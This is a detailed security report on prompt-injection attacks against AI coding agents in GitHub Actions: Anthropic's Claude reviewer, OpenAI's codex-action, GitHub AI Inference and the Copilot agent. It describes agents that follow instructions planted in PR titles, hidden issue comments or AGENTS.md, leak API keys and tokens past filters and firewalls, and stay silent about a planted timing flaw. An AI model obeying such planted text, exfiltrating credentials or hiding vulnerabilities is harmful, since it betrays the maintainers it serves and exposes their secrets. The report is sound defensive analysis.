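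Claude Code has options to allow or forbid specific tools, but the Action used neither, so Claude could use whatever Claude Code permits by default, including some shell commands. A code reviewer needs few shell commands. The allowlist for Anthropic's `/security-review` command, which does the same job in a developer's terminal, contains five Git commands for inspecting changes and a handful of built-in tools, mostly for reading and searching files.

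The instructions for that command also tell Claude not to report user-controlled text in an AI prompt as a vulnerability. The rule is meant to reduce false alarms, but a reviewer who followed it would have missed the flaw in Anthropic's Action.

The Action also passed all of its environment variables to Claude. Claude Code needs the API key to reach the model, but it had little need for the GITHUB_TOKEN, because the Action posts the results itself. Withholding the token from Claude would have been sensible but not enough, because `ps` can also show the environment variables of the program that started Claude.

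### How the credentials came back

Claude returns its review as structured data, and the Action posts the findings as comments on the pull request, so Claude did not need a tool for writing to GitHub. Guan's instructions made Claude put the output of the commands into a finding, and the Action published the credentials as if they were part of a vulnerability report.

A maintainer might not find this suspicious at first, because the Action looks for exposed passwords and keys. The Action filters findings before posting them, but the filter is meant to remove false positives and minor problems, such as missing rate limits, not to catch live credentials.

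The output also appeared in the workflow's log. On a public repository, an attacker could collect it there without leaving any sign in the pull request's conversation. Projects can turn the comments off, but by default the Action also attaches its results to the workflow run as a file, which is a third place where a stolen key could be exposed.

### Which repositories an outsider could attack

In its README, *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, Anthropic recommends a workflow that runs on `pull_request`, which gives a stranger's fork no API key. A public project that copied this workflow unchanged was therefore safe from strangers, whatever they put in a pull request's title.

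| Trigger or setting | Who opens the pull request | Could the title attack work? |
|---|---|---|
| `pull_request` | An outsider, from a fork | No, because the run has no API key |
| `pull_request` | Someone with write access, from a branch in the repository | Yes, but this person could already take the secrets |
| `pull_request_target` | An outsider, from a fork | Yes |
| `pull_request`, in a private repository that sends secrets to forks | Someone the owner has allowed to read the repository | Yes |

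The third row describes the main risk. If a maintainer switched to `pull_request_target` to get outside contributions reviewed, every stranger's pull request would start a run that had access to the API key and included the pull request's title in the prompt.

With the recommended permissions, a stolen GITHUB_TOKEN could change pull requests but not code, so losing the API key would usually be worse. The recommended workflow also downloads the pull request's version of the code, a risky step under the new trigger that GitHub's newer checkout Action is meant to stop.

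People with write access gained little from the flaw, because they could already reveal the secrets by editing the workflow file in their own pull request. The title attack would at most have been less conspicuous.

Guan acknowledges the fork rule and says that some repositories give secrets to these runs, but doesn't estimate how many. VentureBeat's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* (2026) claims more broadly that most AI agent integrations require `pull_request_target` to get secrets. This is true of integrations that review pull requests from forks, but many teams only want reviews of their own work, which Anthropic's recommended workflow can do without `pull_request_target`.

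Guan's test used a repository set up for the demonstration. The test is good evidence that Claude would reveal the credentials once it had them, but it doesn't show that outsiders could reach many real projects this way.

### Anthropic's response

Anthropic first scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, then raised the score to 9.4, which is in the critical range. It paid Guan $100, far less than it paid RyotaK for lower-scored flaws in Claude Code Action.

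VentureBeat notes that Anthropic's bounty program separates findings about agent tools from findings about model safety. This doesn't explain the smaller bounty, because RyotaK's findings were also about an agent tool. Anthropic may have paid less because it considered reviews of strangers' pull requests outside the Action's intended use, but it has not given that as the reason.

Anthropic made one change to the code, which stopped Claude from running `ps` by default. The recommended workflow refers to the Action's `main` branch, so projects that had copied it received the fix automatically, while projects pinned to an earlier commit did not.

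Those projects were unlikely to hear about the problem. As of July 2026, Anthropic had published no numbered releases of the Action, so there were no release notes. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of the three vendors published an advisory or assigned a CVE number. Security scanners that rely on CVE records would therefore have missed the flaw.

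Anthropic told Guan that the Action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" and updated the README to warn that projects should use the Action only on trusted pull requests. The README also recommends a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer's approval before workflows run for any external contributor.

The approval setting misses the main case in which the attack works, which is a run triggered by `pull_request_target`. GitHub supplies secrets to those runs but has traditionally started them without waiting for approval, because the workflow file is the project's own. The setting does hold back a stranger's `pull_request` run, but on a public repository the review can't start even after approval, because approving the run doesn't release any secrets.

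VentureBeat's recommendation to store the API key in a protected GitHub environment fits this case better. GitHub then withholds the key from a job until someone approves it, though the maintainer would still have to read the title before approving.

### What counts as intended use

VentureBeat reports that the Action is meant for trusted input from a project's own developers, and that users who run it on outside contributions accept more risk and are responsible for restricting the agent's permissions. This position is reasonable for a company whose employees write all its code. The recommended trigger also supports it, since a workflow using that trigger cannot review pull requests from forks on a public repository.

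The position is harder to reconcile with how Anthropic introduced the product in August 2025. Anthropic promoted it as an automatic check on new pull requests, and the README did not yet have the warning. An open-source maintainer might reasonably have thought that strangers' code most needed checking.

Users also had few ways to restrict the agent. The README lists settings for the model, time limit, excluded folders and review instructions, but none for Claude's tools. A project could reduce the GITHUB_TOKEN's permissions in the workflow file, but it would probably have had to modify its own copy of the Action to remove Claude's access to shell commands.

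VentureBeat attributes the "not hardened" wording to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests. Guan reported the flaw in October 2025 and Anthropic did not release Opus 4.7 until 2026, so the card can't have predicted the attack, although VentureBeat claims in its headline that it did. The card is better read as Anthropic's acknowledgement of a weakness it already knew about.

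### Why blocking one command is weak protection

Anthropic's fix was a blocklist with one entry. Unlike an allowlist, a blocklist lets an agent do anything that isn't on the list.

Guan objects that other commands can do the same thing. Instead of running `ps`, Claude could use `cat` to print the Linux file that holds a program's environment. If `cat` were also blocked, Claude could still use any other program that can read a file. Guan compares blocklisting to whack-a-mole and argues that tools, secrets and network access should all have allowlists.

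Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack still worked in principle but would need different commands, and that he had not tried a full bypass since the fix. His claim is credible because RyotaK's attack on Anthropic's issue triage workflow used `cat` to read the same kind of file through the same underlying agent.

That attack also shows a problem with Guan's suggested remedy, Claude Code's `--allowed-tools` option. The triage workflow's allowlist did not stop `cat`, which Claude Code permits by default. If a project sets this option without also removing the defaults, its agent may still be able to run commands that the allowlist omits.

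VentureBeat recommends removing shell access from review agents and claims that this would have blocked the attack entirely. It would have stopped the attack as Guan carried it out, but until May 2026, Claude's built-in Read tool could open the environment file without a shell, as Microsoft's researchers later showed. A review agent has to read files, so a safe configuration also has to limit which files the agent can open.

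### The old Action and its successor

The Action seems to have changed little since the fix. In April 2026, Guan said that blocking `ps` was Anthropic's only fix apart from the documentation. As of July, the README still listed no setting for tools, and the default model was still Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025. The feature that removes credentials from subprocesses does not protect these reviews, because it belongs to Claude Code Action and works only when a project uses `allowed_non_write_users`.

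An open community proposal would screen pull request text before it reaches Claude. This could catch crude attempts, including titles like Guan's. VentureBeat advises using such filters only alongside tighter permissions, because fixed patterns miss reworded instructions.

Anthropic has since built another security reviewer, the Claude Security plugin, which can also run in GitHub Actions. Smith (2026) writes in *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge* that the plugin automatically detects vulnerabilities and suggests fixes in pull requests.

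By default, the plugin's job fails on pull requests from forks. In the documentation, Anthropic tells projects to use the job only where they trust everyone who can push code. It warns that contributors can influence the scan through what they put on the branch, get the job to run their code, and have it send requests to the model using the project's credential. It also tells projects to create a separate credential for the job, so they can revoke a stolen one without interrupting anything else.

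The new product therefore still depends on pull requests being trusted, but it partly enforces that requirement itself. If a maintainer tries to scan a stranger's contribution, the check fails, whether or not the maintainer has read the warning. Projects that still use the 2025 Action have to switch to the new product to get this default.

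## OpenAI: the Codex action and its two safeguards

Anthropic's Action relied mainly on its actor check to keep strangers' instructions away from Claude. OpenAI's codex-action, released in October 2025, had a similar check and a setting called `safety-strategy`, which limits what Codex can do on the runner. In December 2025, Daelman concluded that a workflow was vulnerable only if its maintainers had weakened both safeguards. That describes the risk to the OpenAI API key well, but later tests showed that attackers could still use injected text to distort a code review and copy a GitHub token with `safety-strategy` at its default.

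### The actor check and the proxy

By default, codex-action runs only if the person who triggered the workflow has write access. Maintainers can admit other people by listing their usernames under `allow-users`. An asterisk there admits everyone, as it does in Anthropic's equivalent setting. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the ten AI Actions that appeared most often in its collection of workflows and found that only OpenAI's and Anthropic's had settings for who could start them.

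The API key has its own protection. Codex sends its requests through a proxy on the same machine, which adds the key, so Codex doesn't need a copy. But Codex could still read the key from the proxy's memory if it had administrator rights.

Codex also runs its commands in a sandbox. In the October release, the default sandbox let Codex change files in the project's folder but gave it no network access.

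### The four safety strategies

On GitHub's own runners, the default account can use `sudo` to run commands with administrator rights without entering a password. The `safety-strategy` setting determines whether Codex keeps that ability.

| Setting | What the Action does | Does it protect the API key? |
|---|---|---|
| `drop-sudo` (default) | Removes the account's right to use `sudo` for the rest of the job | Yes |
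| `unprivileged-user` | Runs Codex under a separate account that the maintainers have set up | Yes, if that account has no administrator rights |
| `read-only` | Stops Codex from changing files or using the network directly | Not by itself |
| `unsafe` | Nothing | No |

The `read-only` strategy protects the key less well than the default, `drop-sudo`, although it sounds like the strictest of the four. It leaves Codex with `sudo`, so Codex can steal the key by reading the files in which Linux exposes other programs' memory and environment. Codex can then leak the key without network access, because the workflow will usually publish Codex's final message. In its security guidance, OpenAI gives a worked example of this leak and remarks that it often surprises developers. A project that wants both protections can keep `drop-sudo` and set Codex's separate `sandbox` option to `read-only`.

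The Action has no supported sandbox on Windows runners, so it stops with an error unless the workflow uses `unsafe`. A project that runs Codex on Windows therefore has only the actor check as a safeguard.

### What Aikido found

Daelman covers Codex briefly in the PromptPwnd report. He writes that `allow-users: "*"` disables the write-access check, that `safety-strategy` is secure by default, and that "both allow-users and safety-strategy need to be misconfigured" for Codex to be vulnerable.

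By this account, the problem is a dangerous configuration, not a flaw in the Action. Both settings worked as OpenAI had documented, and projects that kept the defaults had both protections. Daelman names no repository that ran Codex with the dangerous combination and gives no test results for Codex.

His rule understates the risk to everything except the API key. Without `sudo`, Codex can't read the proxy's memory, but it can still read and write files in the project's folder and control the text of its reply. An attacker who wants to exploit any of these abilities needs only the first setting to be open.

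### OpenAI's example code review

The example workflow in the October README pasted the pull request's title and body into the prompt but split the work between two jobs. The first ran Codex with a GITHUB_TOKEN that could only read the repository's contents. The second, which contained no agent, ran on a fresh machine with permission to write to issues and pull requests, and posted Codex's final message as a comment. It passed the message to its script in an environment variable, which ruled out shell injection.

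As published, the example did not review pull requests from outside contributors. It used the `pull_request` trigger, which does not give the API key to runs from forks, and the actor check would also have stopped the run. To have the action review these pull requests, a maintainer would have had to switch to `pull_request_target` and loosen the `allow-users` setting.

If a maintainer did both, an injected instruction could control what the comment contained. The second job checked only that the message was not empty, so a false approval or a malicious link would have appeared on the pull request as the project's own review. An attacker could also have run up the project's OpenAI bill. The injected instruction could not make Codex push code, merge the pull request or edit somebody else's issue, because the first job's token did not allow those actions.

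In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested the example on real GitHub runners, using repositories they created for each run and then deleted. They put their instructions either in the pull request's body or in AGENTS.md, the file where a project keeps its standing instructions for Codex. One attack told Codex to include the job's GitHub token in its reply. The other added a security module with a flaw that lets an attacker guess secret values by timing the program's responses, and told Codex not to report the flaw.

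| Attack | gpt-4o-mini | gpt-5 | gpt-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token theft through the pull request body | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hidden flaw through the pull request body | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Token theft through AGENTS.md | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hidden flaw through AGENTS.md | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The gpt-5 results show why the file is the more dangerous route. The model refused instructions in the body but followed them in AGENTS.md, which Codex loads as project guidance. The workflow had checked out the pull request's version of the code, so the contributor had written that guidance. The newest model resisted all four attacks, but five failures are weak evidence of safety because, by the researchers' calculation, they are compatible with a success rate of up to 43%.

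In these tests, `safety-strategy` had its default value. Codex could steal the token without `sudo` because the checkout step had saved a copy on disk, as in Google's triage workflow.

The stolen token was of little use in this workflow. It could only read code, which anyone can do on a public repository. It had also probably expired before the attacker saw it, since the second job posts the comment only after the first has finished. A project that had merged the two jobs, or given the first one more permissions, would have been at greater risk.

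The distorted review is the more serious result, and splitting the jobs doesn't prevent it. Isbarov and colleagues found that removing Markdown files from the checkout stopped the attacks through AGENTS.md, but the agent then couldn't review documentation changes. They don't explain how an outsider would get past the Action's actor check, so their tests show what an injection can do once Codex is running but don't measure how many projects a stranger could attack.

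### The wildcard in OpenAI's own repository

OpenAI opened `allow-users` to everyone in at least two workflows in its Codex repository because both had to respond to strangers' issues. Neither workflow needed a weaker `safety-strategy`.

One of them labels new issues. In the simplified version that Wang and colleagues use as their main example, the first job pastes an issue's title and body into the prompt, and the second applies the labels Codex returns. They point out that an injection can reach the second job through Codex's answer, even though the agent never has that job's token. Here the likely damage is a wrong label, but a later job that ran the answer as a command would be much more dangerous.

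The other workflow looks for duplicate issues. OpenAI added it on October 2, 2025, according to the commit history in *Agent IDE*, a fork of the Codex repository. The developer said that downloading the list of issues in advance was a little "hand-holdy" but allowed Codex to run in read-only mode without a network connection.

By April 2026, OpenAI's *Issue Deduplicator* used the wildcard and kept `safety-strategy` at its default. The jobs that ran an agent could only read code, and a separate job posted the comment. Codex had to return a list of issues and a reason in a fixed JSON format, and only the list went into the comment. This is more restrictive than the README's example, which publishes the agent's whole message. A small gap remained because the format required text for each issue and no later step checked that the text was a number. An injected instruction could probably have put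 a short message or a link there instead.

Elad Meged, who had reported Google's folder-trust flaw, found a more serious weakness in an earlier version. He presented it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, along with attacks on Google's and Anthropic's agents that, as Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reported, could begin with a single untrusted issue. According to notes on the talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, the workflow ran Codex twice in the same job and the same folder:

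1. An outsider opens an issue with instructions for the first Codex run.
2. The first run writes an AGENTS.md file in the shared folder and gives a normal answer.
3. The workflow checks the answer, finds nothing wrong and continues.
4. The second run loads AGENTS.md as its own instructions, with access to a GitHub token.

This attack did not require administrator rights, so `drop-sudo` did not stop it. Checking the agent's output also fails here, because the attacker's instructions were in a file the check did not cover.

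It is less clear how much the attacker could have gained. In the notes on the talk, the second run applies a label. But when OpenAI introduced two passes to the duplicate finder, it described the second in its change notes as another search, limited to open issues. The notes on the talk may have mixed up OpenAI's two workflows.

According to the same notes, OpenAI responded by giving each run its own job and checkout, making the sandbox read-only and adding AGENTS.md to the files that Codex protects. The April version already had separate jobs, though the reason given in a comment in the file was practical: the first run might have removed `sudo` from the machine. That version did not set a read-only sandbox. Only the protection for AGENTS.md would help other projects.

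### What OpenAI changed after October 2025

OpenAI's security guidance as of June 2026 and its README as of September 2026 are more cautious than the October README. The October README already linked to a security page, so some of the advice may date from the original release.

| Subject | README in October 2025 | Later version | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | `allow-bots`, if turned on, let apps and bots skip the actor check | It covers only GitHub's own `github-actions[bot]`, and maintainers must name any others | Code |
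| Instruction files | No warning | Treat AGENTS.md from a pull request as untrusted | Documentation |
| Shell quoting | The example put a branch name directly into a script | Use quoted environment variables, as the new example does | Documentation |
| Order of steps | Later scripts in the job could call Codex again | Run the Action last, because direct calls lack its protections | Documentation |
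| Saved GitHub token | The example's checkout step left it on disk | The example tells the checkout step not to save it | Documentation |
| `drop-sudo` | Removed the right to use `sudo` | Also blocks other ways of gaining administrator rights | Default |

The old bot setting, when turned on, carried the same risk from strangers' apps that RyotaK found in Claude Code Action. OpenAI now rejects a wildcard for bots but still accepts one for people.

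The old shell script was hard to attack as written, because outsiders can't choose the name of a branch in the project they contribute to. The danger was that maintainers would copy the pattern and use it for an issue title.

OpenAI recommends running Codex last in a job, warning that Codex could leave programs running, overwrite the code of other Actions on the machine, or plant a Git hook that a later step would run. Stawinski had used the same kind of delayed execution against Claude Code Action. Moving later steps to a second job avoids the problem because that job starts on a clean runner, provided it doesn't reuse files from the first.

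The stronger `drop-sudo` is the most important new default. On Linux, it now blocks access to several system services, including Docker, a program for running containers. Anyone who can send commands to Docker can usually gain control of the whole machine, so removing `sudo` alone may have left another way to get the API key. The Action also prevents Codex, and any program it starts, from gaining new privileges on the host machine.

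OpenAI had moved the `v1` label to version 1.6 of the Action by March 2026. Projects that refer to `v1` therefore receive the code changes automatically, but not the improvements to the example. OpenAI's September example still pastes the pull request's title and body into the prompt.

There is no record of OpenAI responding to Aikido's finding. Daelman writes that Aikido notified the affected vendors, but he reports only Google's fix. The Action's code did not change in the two months after his report. On February 5, 2026, a paying customer complained in ChrisWiles (2026), *This action needs serious investment*, that the last commit was from November 19. Aikido's finding did not call for new defaults, because both settings already defaulted to their safe values. OpenAI's later guidance does not connect the changes to Aikido, and the Action's security page listed no advisories in June 2026.

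## GitHub: the AI Inference action and the Copilot coding agent

GitHub released two AI products in 2025 and runs the service that the other vendors' Actions depend on. Its AI Inference action only sends a prompt to a model and passes the reply to the next step. The Copilot coding agent writes code and runs commands on a runner. In December 2025, Daelman warned about an optional setting in AI Inference. In April 2026, Guan published an attack in which Copilot leaked its own credentials. This attack is the last of the three cases in Comment and Control.

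### What AI Inference does by default

GitHub created the Action's repository in April 2025, and 1,547 repositories were using the Action by December 1, according to DevOps Actions' *AI Inference* (2025). The Action called models through GitHub Models, which gave GitHub users access to models from several companies.

By default, the model in GitHub's AI Inference action has no tools. *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, a comparison of popular AI Actions by the cloud security company Wiz, lists AI Inference as having no shell and no ability to write files or push code. An injected instruction can therefore change only the model's reply.

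The Action also doesn't check who triggered the workflow. If a workflow runs it on new issues, any stranger's issue reaches the model. Maintainers who want to restrict this have to add a condition to the workflow file. For runs started by comments, Wiz suggests checking that the commenter is an owner, member or collaborator of the project.

### The `enable-github-mcp` setting

Maintainers can give the model tools by turning on `enable-github-mcp`, which is off by default. The Action then connects to GitHub's hosted MCP server and gets a list of tools for working with repositories, issues and pull requests. In *How to actually use Model Context Protocol*, Goedecke describes the code he wrote for this, which lets the model use the tools for up to five rounds.

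Turning on the setting is not enough to connect the tools, because the Action falls back on the job's GITHUB_TOKEN, which the server rejects. Maintainers also have to supply either a personal access token or a token from a GitHub App they have installed, so they are unlikely to connect the tools by accident.

A personal access token can be more dangerous than the GITHUB_TOKEN it replaces, because it can cover every repository its owner can use. GitHub recommends an app token instead because it is short-lived and can have narrower permissions. Two releases in November and December 2025 updated the documentation to clarify the token requirements. But in June 2026, the file that defines the inputs for *AI Inference* still listed a personal access token as required, so a maintainer who relied on that description would have chosen the riskier option.

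Daelman wrote that when the setting is on, a successful prompt injection lets an attacker use the MCP server with "privileged GitHub tokens". He reported no test of this and named no affected project. He also didn't say what the attacker could do with the server's tools, and other sources disagree. Wiz lists creating pull requests and copying repositories as possible through MCP, while GitHub (2025) described the connection as read-only, and still did in June 2026.

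Goedecke's code supports GitHub's description. With each request, the Action sends a header that restricts the server to read-only tools. The model doesn't control this header, so an injected instruction can't remove it. Wiz may have listed what the server can do when other programs call it.

Read-only tools can still leak information. Suppose a maintainer supplies a personal access token that can read the company's private repositories, and the workflow posts the model's reply as a comment. A stranger could open an issue that instructs the model to fetch a private file and include it in the reply. Maintainers can also add a group of tools for security alerts, which may describe unfixed flaws in the project.

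Goedecke warns that anyone who controls the model's input can trigger tool calls, so the token should never have more privileges than the person interacting with the model. If a workflow answers issues from strangers, its token should therefore be able to read only what is public.

### When a later step uses the reply

An injected instruction can cause harm even when the model has no tools, because the workflow may act on the model's reply. An example workflow in a GitHub tutorial checks whether bug reports contain enough detail. When somebody opens an issue with a bug label, the workflow puts the issue's title and body into the prompt. The model should return `pass` if the report is complete, or a friendly note about what is missing. The next step posts any reply other than `pass` as a comment.

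An attacker could use this workflow to publish a message under the project bot's name, perhaps with a link to a malicious download. The attacker could not make the model leak the GITHUB_TOKEN, because the model has no tool to read it.

Another example in the tutorial drafts release notes. When a maintainer merges a pull request, the workflow sends the pull request's title, description, comments and reviews to a model, then adds the model's one-line summary to an issue. It calls GitHub Models from the command line instead of through the Action, but the risk is similar. A stranger who commented on the pull request before the merge could influence what the project tells its users about the release.

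eimoon.com's Chinese translation of the tutorial, *在 Actions 中集成 GitHub Models,自动化你的项目工作流*, includes a warning about prompt injection, so GitHub's version probably had one at some point. It advises giving a workflow only the permissions it needs, for example by withholding write access to issues from a workflow that only reads them. That example doesn't apply to the bug report workflow, which needs write access to post a comment.

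The greatest danger comes from a later step that runs the reply as code. Maintainers can do this without intending to, and the first example in the Action's README contains the mistake. It prints the model's reply with this line:

```yaml
run: echo "${{ steps.inference.outputs.response }}"
```

This line is open to the same shell injection as a script that contains an issue's text, but here the dangerous text comes from the model. The README's example is safe because its prompt is "Hello!" and a maintainer has to start the workflow by hand.

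But if a maintainer copies the line into a workflow that reads issues, an outsider can tell the model what to return and so run a command on the runner. The command can use any credentials available to that step, even though the model itself has no shell access. The Action's default limit of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, is more than enough for such a command.

Passing the reply through an environment variable prevents this attack, whatever the model returns. The line was in the README in 2025 and was still there in June 2026.

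GitHub fixed a related weakness in the Action's code. Maintainers can keep their prompts in a structured file with separate system and user messages and placeholders for outside text. Since version 2.0.2, released in November 2025, the Action fills in the placeholders after reading the file's structure, according to the release notes in DevOps Actions' *AI Inference* (2025). Before that, it filled them in first, so outside text with the right line breaks and spacing could probably have added a message, including one marked as a system message. The release notes list the change as an ordinary fix, with no mention of security.

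### The end of GitHub Models

By June 2026, maintainers could also have AI Inference send its prompts through Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent. This option ignored `enable-github-mcp` and had its own tool allowlist, which was empty by default. A maintainer could add shell commands and file writing to that list, which would make AI Inference an agent like the other vendors' products. The Action still had no setting to control who could start it.

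GitHub shut down GitHub Models on July 30, 2026, including for existing customers (GitHub, 2026). Workflows that kept the 2025 defaults relied on that service, so text injected into them no longer reaches a model. Projects that switch to Copilot CLI have to decide again which tools to allow.

### Instructions hidden in an issue

The Copilot coding agent has responded only to people with write access since its early months, according to documentation GitHub had published by June 2025. As with Claude Code Action, this actor check stops strangers from starting the agent, but they can still write an issue that a maintainer assigns to it.

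An attacker therefore has to write an issue that a maintainer will want Copilot to handle. Guan did this by hiding text in an HTML comment, a note that web developers leave in a page's source. GitHub stores the text of an issue in Markdown, a simple formatting language that accepts some HTML. GitHub leaves out the HTML comment when it displays the issue, but the stored text still contains it.

In Guan's test, the maintainer saw a short debugging request, but Copilot received the issue's stored text, which also contained the attacker's instructions. A maintainer could have found them by opening the issue for editing, but few people would do that before assigning an ordinary bug report. SecurityWeek notes that this was the only one of the three Comment and Control attacks that required any action by the victim.

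GitHub had anticipated hidden text and, in its June 2025 documentation, promised a filter for characters that the website does not display. In a post on its security principles for agents, GitHub described a broader filter, which tries to remove text hidden with Unicode or HTML tags so that the agent receives only what maintainers can see.

The filter apparently worked against HTML comments in the summer of 2025. *Prompt injection engineering for attackers*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, reports that GitHub removed such comments before passing an issue to Copilot. Trail of Bits' researchers had to hide their instructions with other markup, and Copilot opened a pull request that put a backdoor in their demonstration web application.

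Guan's later attack nevertheless used an HTML comment. GitHub may have changed the filter by then, or the filter may not have covered the way Copilot fetched Guan's issue. Guan doesn't address the discrepancy, and GitHub's published replies to him don't mention the filter.

Khan's *Copilot or Coconspirator* describes a separate attack in which the maintainer could not see the malicious instructions when assigning the issue, even by requesting the raw text from GitHub. Copilot then added a vulnerability to the project's automation that the attacker could trigger from their own account. Khan classifies part of the attack as a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, like the title change that worked against Claude.

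### The three runtime protections

GitHub did not rely only on the filter and the model. It gave Copilot three protections that operate while the agent is working:

- Environment filtering removes sensitive values from the environment of the shell in which Copilot runs commands.
- Secret scanning checks Copilot's changes for text that looks like a credential before Copilot pushes them to GitHub.
- A network firewall limits the internet addresses that Copilot can contact.

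In the test, Guan got credentials past all three. Copilot saved them in a file and included the file in its pull request, which anyone can read if the repository is public. The firewall could not easily have prevented this, because Copilot also delivers its legitimate work through pull requests. A maintainer reviewing the pull request might have noticed the odd file, but the attacker could already have copied it by then.

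The file contained four credentials, including the job's GITHUB_TOKEN and a token for Copilot's service. In the post that ThreatCluster reproduces, Guan warns that the attacks could expose any secret on the runner, including those defined by the project. The Copilot agent, however, receives only the secrets that maintainers have added to a special `copilot` environment, according to *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*, a copy of the documentation from Microsoft, GitHub's parent company. A project that had added none would expose only the agent's own credentials.

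According to the same documentation, Copilot can push only to branches whose names begin with `copilot/`, and workflows triggered by its pull requests do not run until a maintainer approves them. Guan does not report whether these limits also applied to someone using a stolen token.

### GitHub's response to Guan

Guan's post does not give the date of the report to GitHub, but Guan probably submitted it between October 2025 and March 2026. It went through HackerOne, a service that handles vulnerability reports for companies, and its number is higher than that of the October 2025 report to Anthropic, which suggests it came later. GitHub paid the bounty in March 2026, according to an article from The Register that ThreatCluster reposted. The report may well date from 2026, although the product it concerns came out in 2025.

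GitHub first closed the report as "Informative", a label for reports that don't require a fix. It called the problem a known issue without significant security risk and told Guan it could not reproduce the attack. Guan replied with code extracted from Copilot's program, including the list of values that the environment filter was supposed to remove. This was a strong argument, because GitHub would not have needed the filter if it considered the exposure harmless.

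GitHub reopened the report and awarded $500. It described the flaw as an architectural limitation of Copilot's runtime that it had already identified, and wrote that it was "actively exploring ways to further restrict this". Neither Guan's post nor SecurityWeek's article mentions a fix.

If GitHub changes the runtime, every user should get the change at once, because projects don't install the Copilot coding agent or pin a version of it. They can't be left on an old release, as users of the other vendors' Actions were, but they also can't apply a fix themselves. Until GitHub makes one, they can keep valuable secrets out of the `copilot` environment and read the source of a stranger's issue before assigning it to the agent.

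### Changes to pull request triggers

GitHub owns the platform, so it can also make changes that affect every vendor's agents. In December 2025, it changed `pull_request_target` to always take the workflow file from the default branch. At the same time, it made a less prominent change to environments, which are named groups of secrets with rules about which jobs may use them. A common rule limits the secrets to jobs that run from certain branches.

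For pull requests, GitHub used to check that rule against the name of the contributor's branch, which the contributor chooses. Since December 8, GitHub has checked it against the reference the workflow runs from, so an outsider can no longer get secrets by giving a branch a permitted name.

The new rule has a drawback for projects that keep an AI provider's key in an environment. A `pull_request_target` run now counts as coming from the default branch, even when a stranger's pull request started it, so limiting the environment to the default branch doesn't keep the key from that run. Maintainers who want to withhold the key also have to require someone's approval before the job can use it.

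GitHub described the December changes as first steps. In a discussion with users, it acknowledged that projects needed more ways to restrict risky triggers and promised to publish its plans.

The next major step was the June 2026 version of `actions/checkout`, which blocks downloads of a fork's code in the most common dangerous cases. GitHub also added the restriction to older supported versions, on July 20 according to Griffiths, who writes a newsletter for developers. Workflows that refer to a major version such as `v4` received the restriction automatically.

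This default also protects some AI agents, because under `pull_request_target` it can keep a fork's code, including any `AGENTS.md` or `.mcp.json` file, off the runner. But GitHub warns that it covers neither runs started by a comment nor workflows that download the code with Git commands.

Projects that need a fork's code under this trigger can turn the protection off with the `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` setting. GitHub chose a conspicuous name so that reviewers and automatic scanners would notice it.

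### Separating reading from writing

GitHub's most thorough response to prompt injection came in a new product, Agentic Workflows. SC World's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows* says it first became available in February 2026. Maintainers describe a task in plain language, and GitHub's software converts the description into an ordinary workflow that runs an agent such as Copilot or Claude. According to ByteByteGo's *The Security Architecture of GitHub Agentic Workflow*, GitHub designed the product assuming that the agent might try to steal keys or fill the repository with junk.

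The agent can read the repository but can't change it directly. To post a comment, it submits a request, and a separate part of the workflow posts the comment if the maintainers have allowed that kind of output. *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, a guide from the software vendor Aident, includes a sample configuration that permits one comment per run and nothing else. This configuration would prevent an injected instruction from rewriting an issue's description, as Daelman's did in the test on Gemini CLI.

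GitHub uses the product to label issues in the repository where it develops Agentic Workflows. GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) describes a run on May 29 in which the agent labeled two issues in about ten minutes without human involvement. A firewall limited the agent's network access to GitHub and a few other approved addresses. The workflow also publishes the agent's reasons for each label so maintainers can check its decisions. An injected instruction might still produce a wrong label or put misleading text in the published reasons.

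An agent with restricted write access can still disclose private data that it can read. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (July 2026) reported an attack by researchers at Noma Security. They opened an issue in a public repository, and an Agentic Workflow responded by reading a private repository and posting its contents in a public comment. The workflow had permission to do both, so the attack didn't require a stolen token or an unauthorized change. Giving AI Inference a personal access token could create the same risk.

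The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports the researchers' view that no code change can fix the flaw, and adds that GitHub had not yet documented it. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes the workflow as misconfigured. GitHub can't guarantee that a model will ignore a malicious issue, but maintainers can prevent this leak by denying the agent access to private repositories. A line in Aident's sample configuration does this by limiting the agent to the repository in which it runs.

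## Which fixes changed defaults and which changed only documentation

Whether a project is still exposed to one of these flaws depends on how its maintainers set up the workflow and what kind of fix the vendor made. In the table, "default" means a configuration the project had without its maintainers choosing anything risky, and "opt-in" means one they had to turn on.

| Product and flaw | Outside text | Who had to act, besides the attacker | Exposed configuration | At risk | Report to working fix |
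|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI: issue triage | Issue title and body | No one | Google's own workflow and example | Gemini key, GITHUB_TOKEN, Google Cloud token | 4 days, in one repository |
| Gemini CLI: command limits ignored | Issue title and body | No one | Default behavior under `--yolo` | Any credential on the runner | 8 days |
| Gemini CLI: folder trust | Configuration files in a pull request | No one or a maintainer, depending on the trigger | Default | Any credential on the runner | Unknown |
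| Gemini CLI: key in a comment | Issue title and comments | No one | Unclear | Gemini key | Unknown; new prompts only |
| Claude Code Action: edited title | Pull request title | A maintainer who calls Claude | Default | Anthropic key, GitHub App token | 179 days |
| Claude Code Action: bots | Issue or pull request opened by an app | No one | Default in agent mode | Anthropic key, GitHub App token | 4 days |
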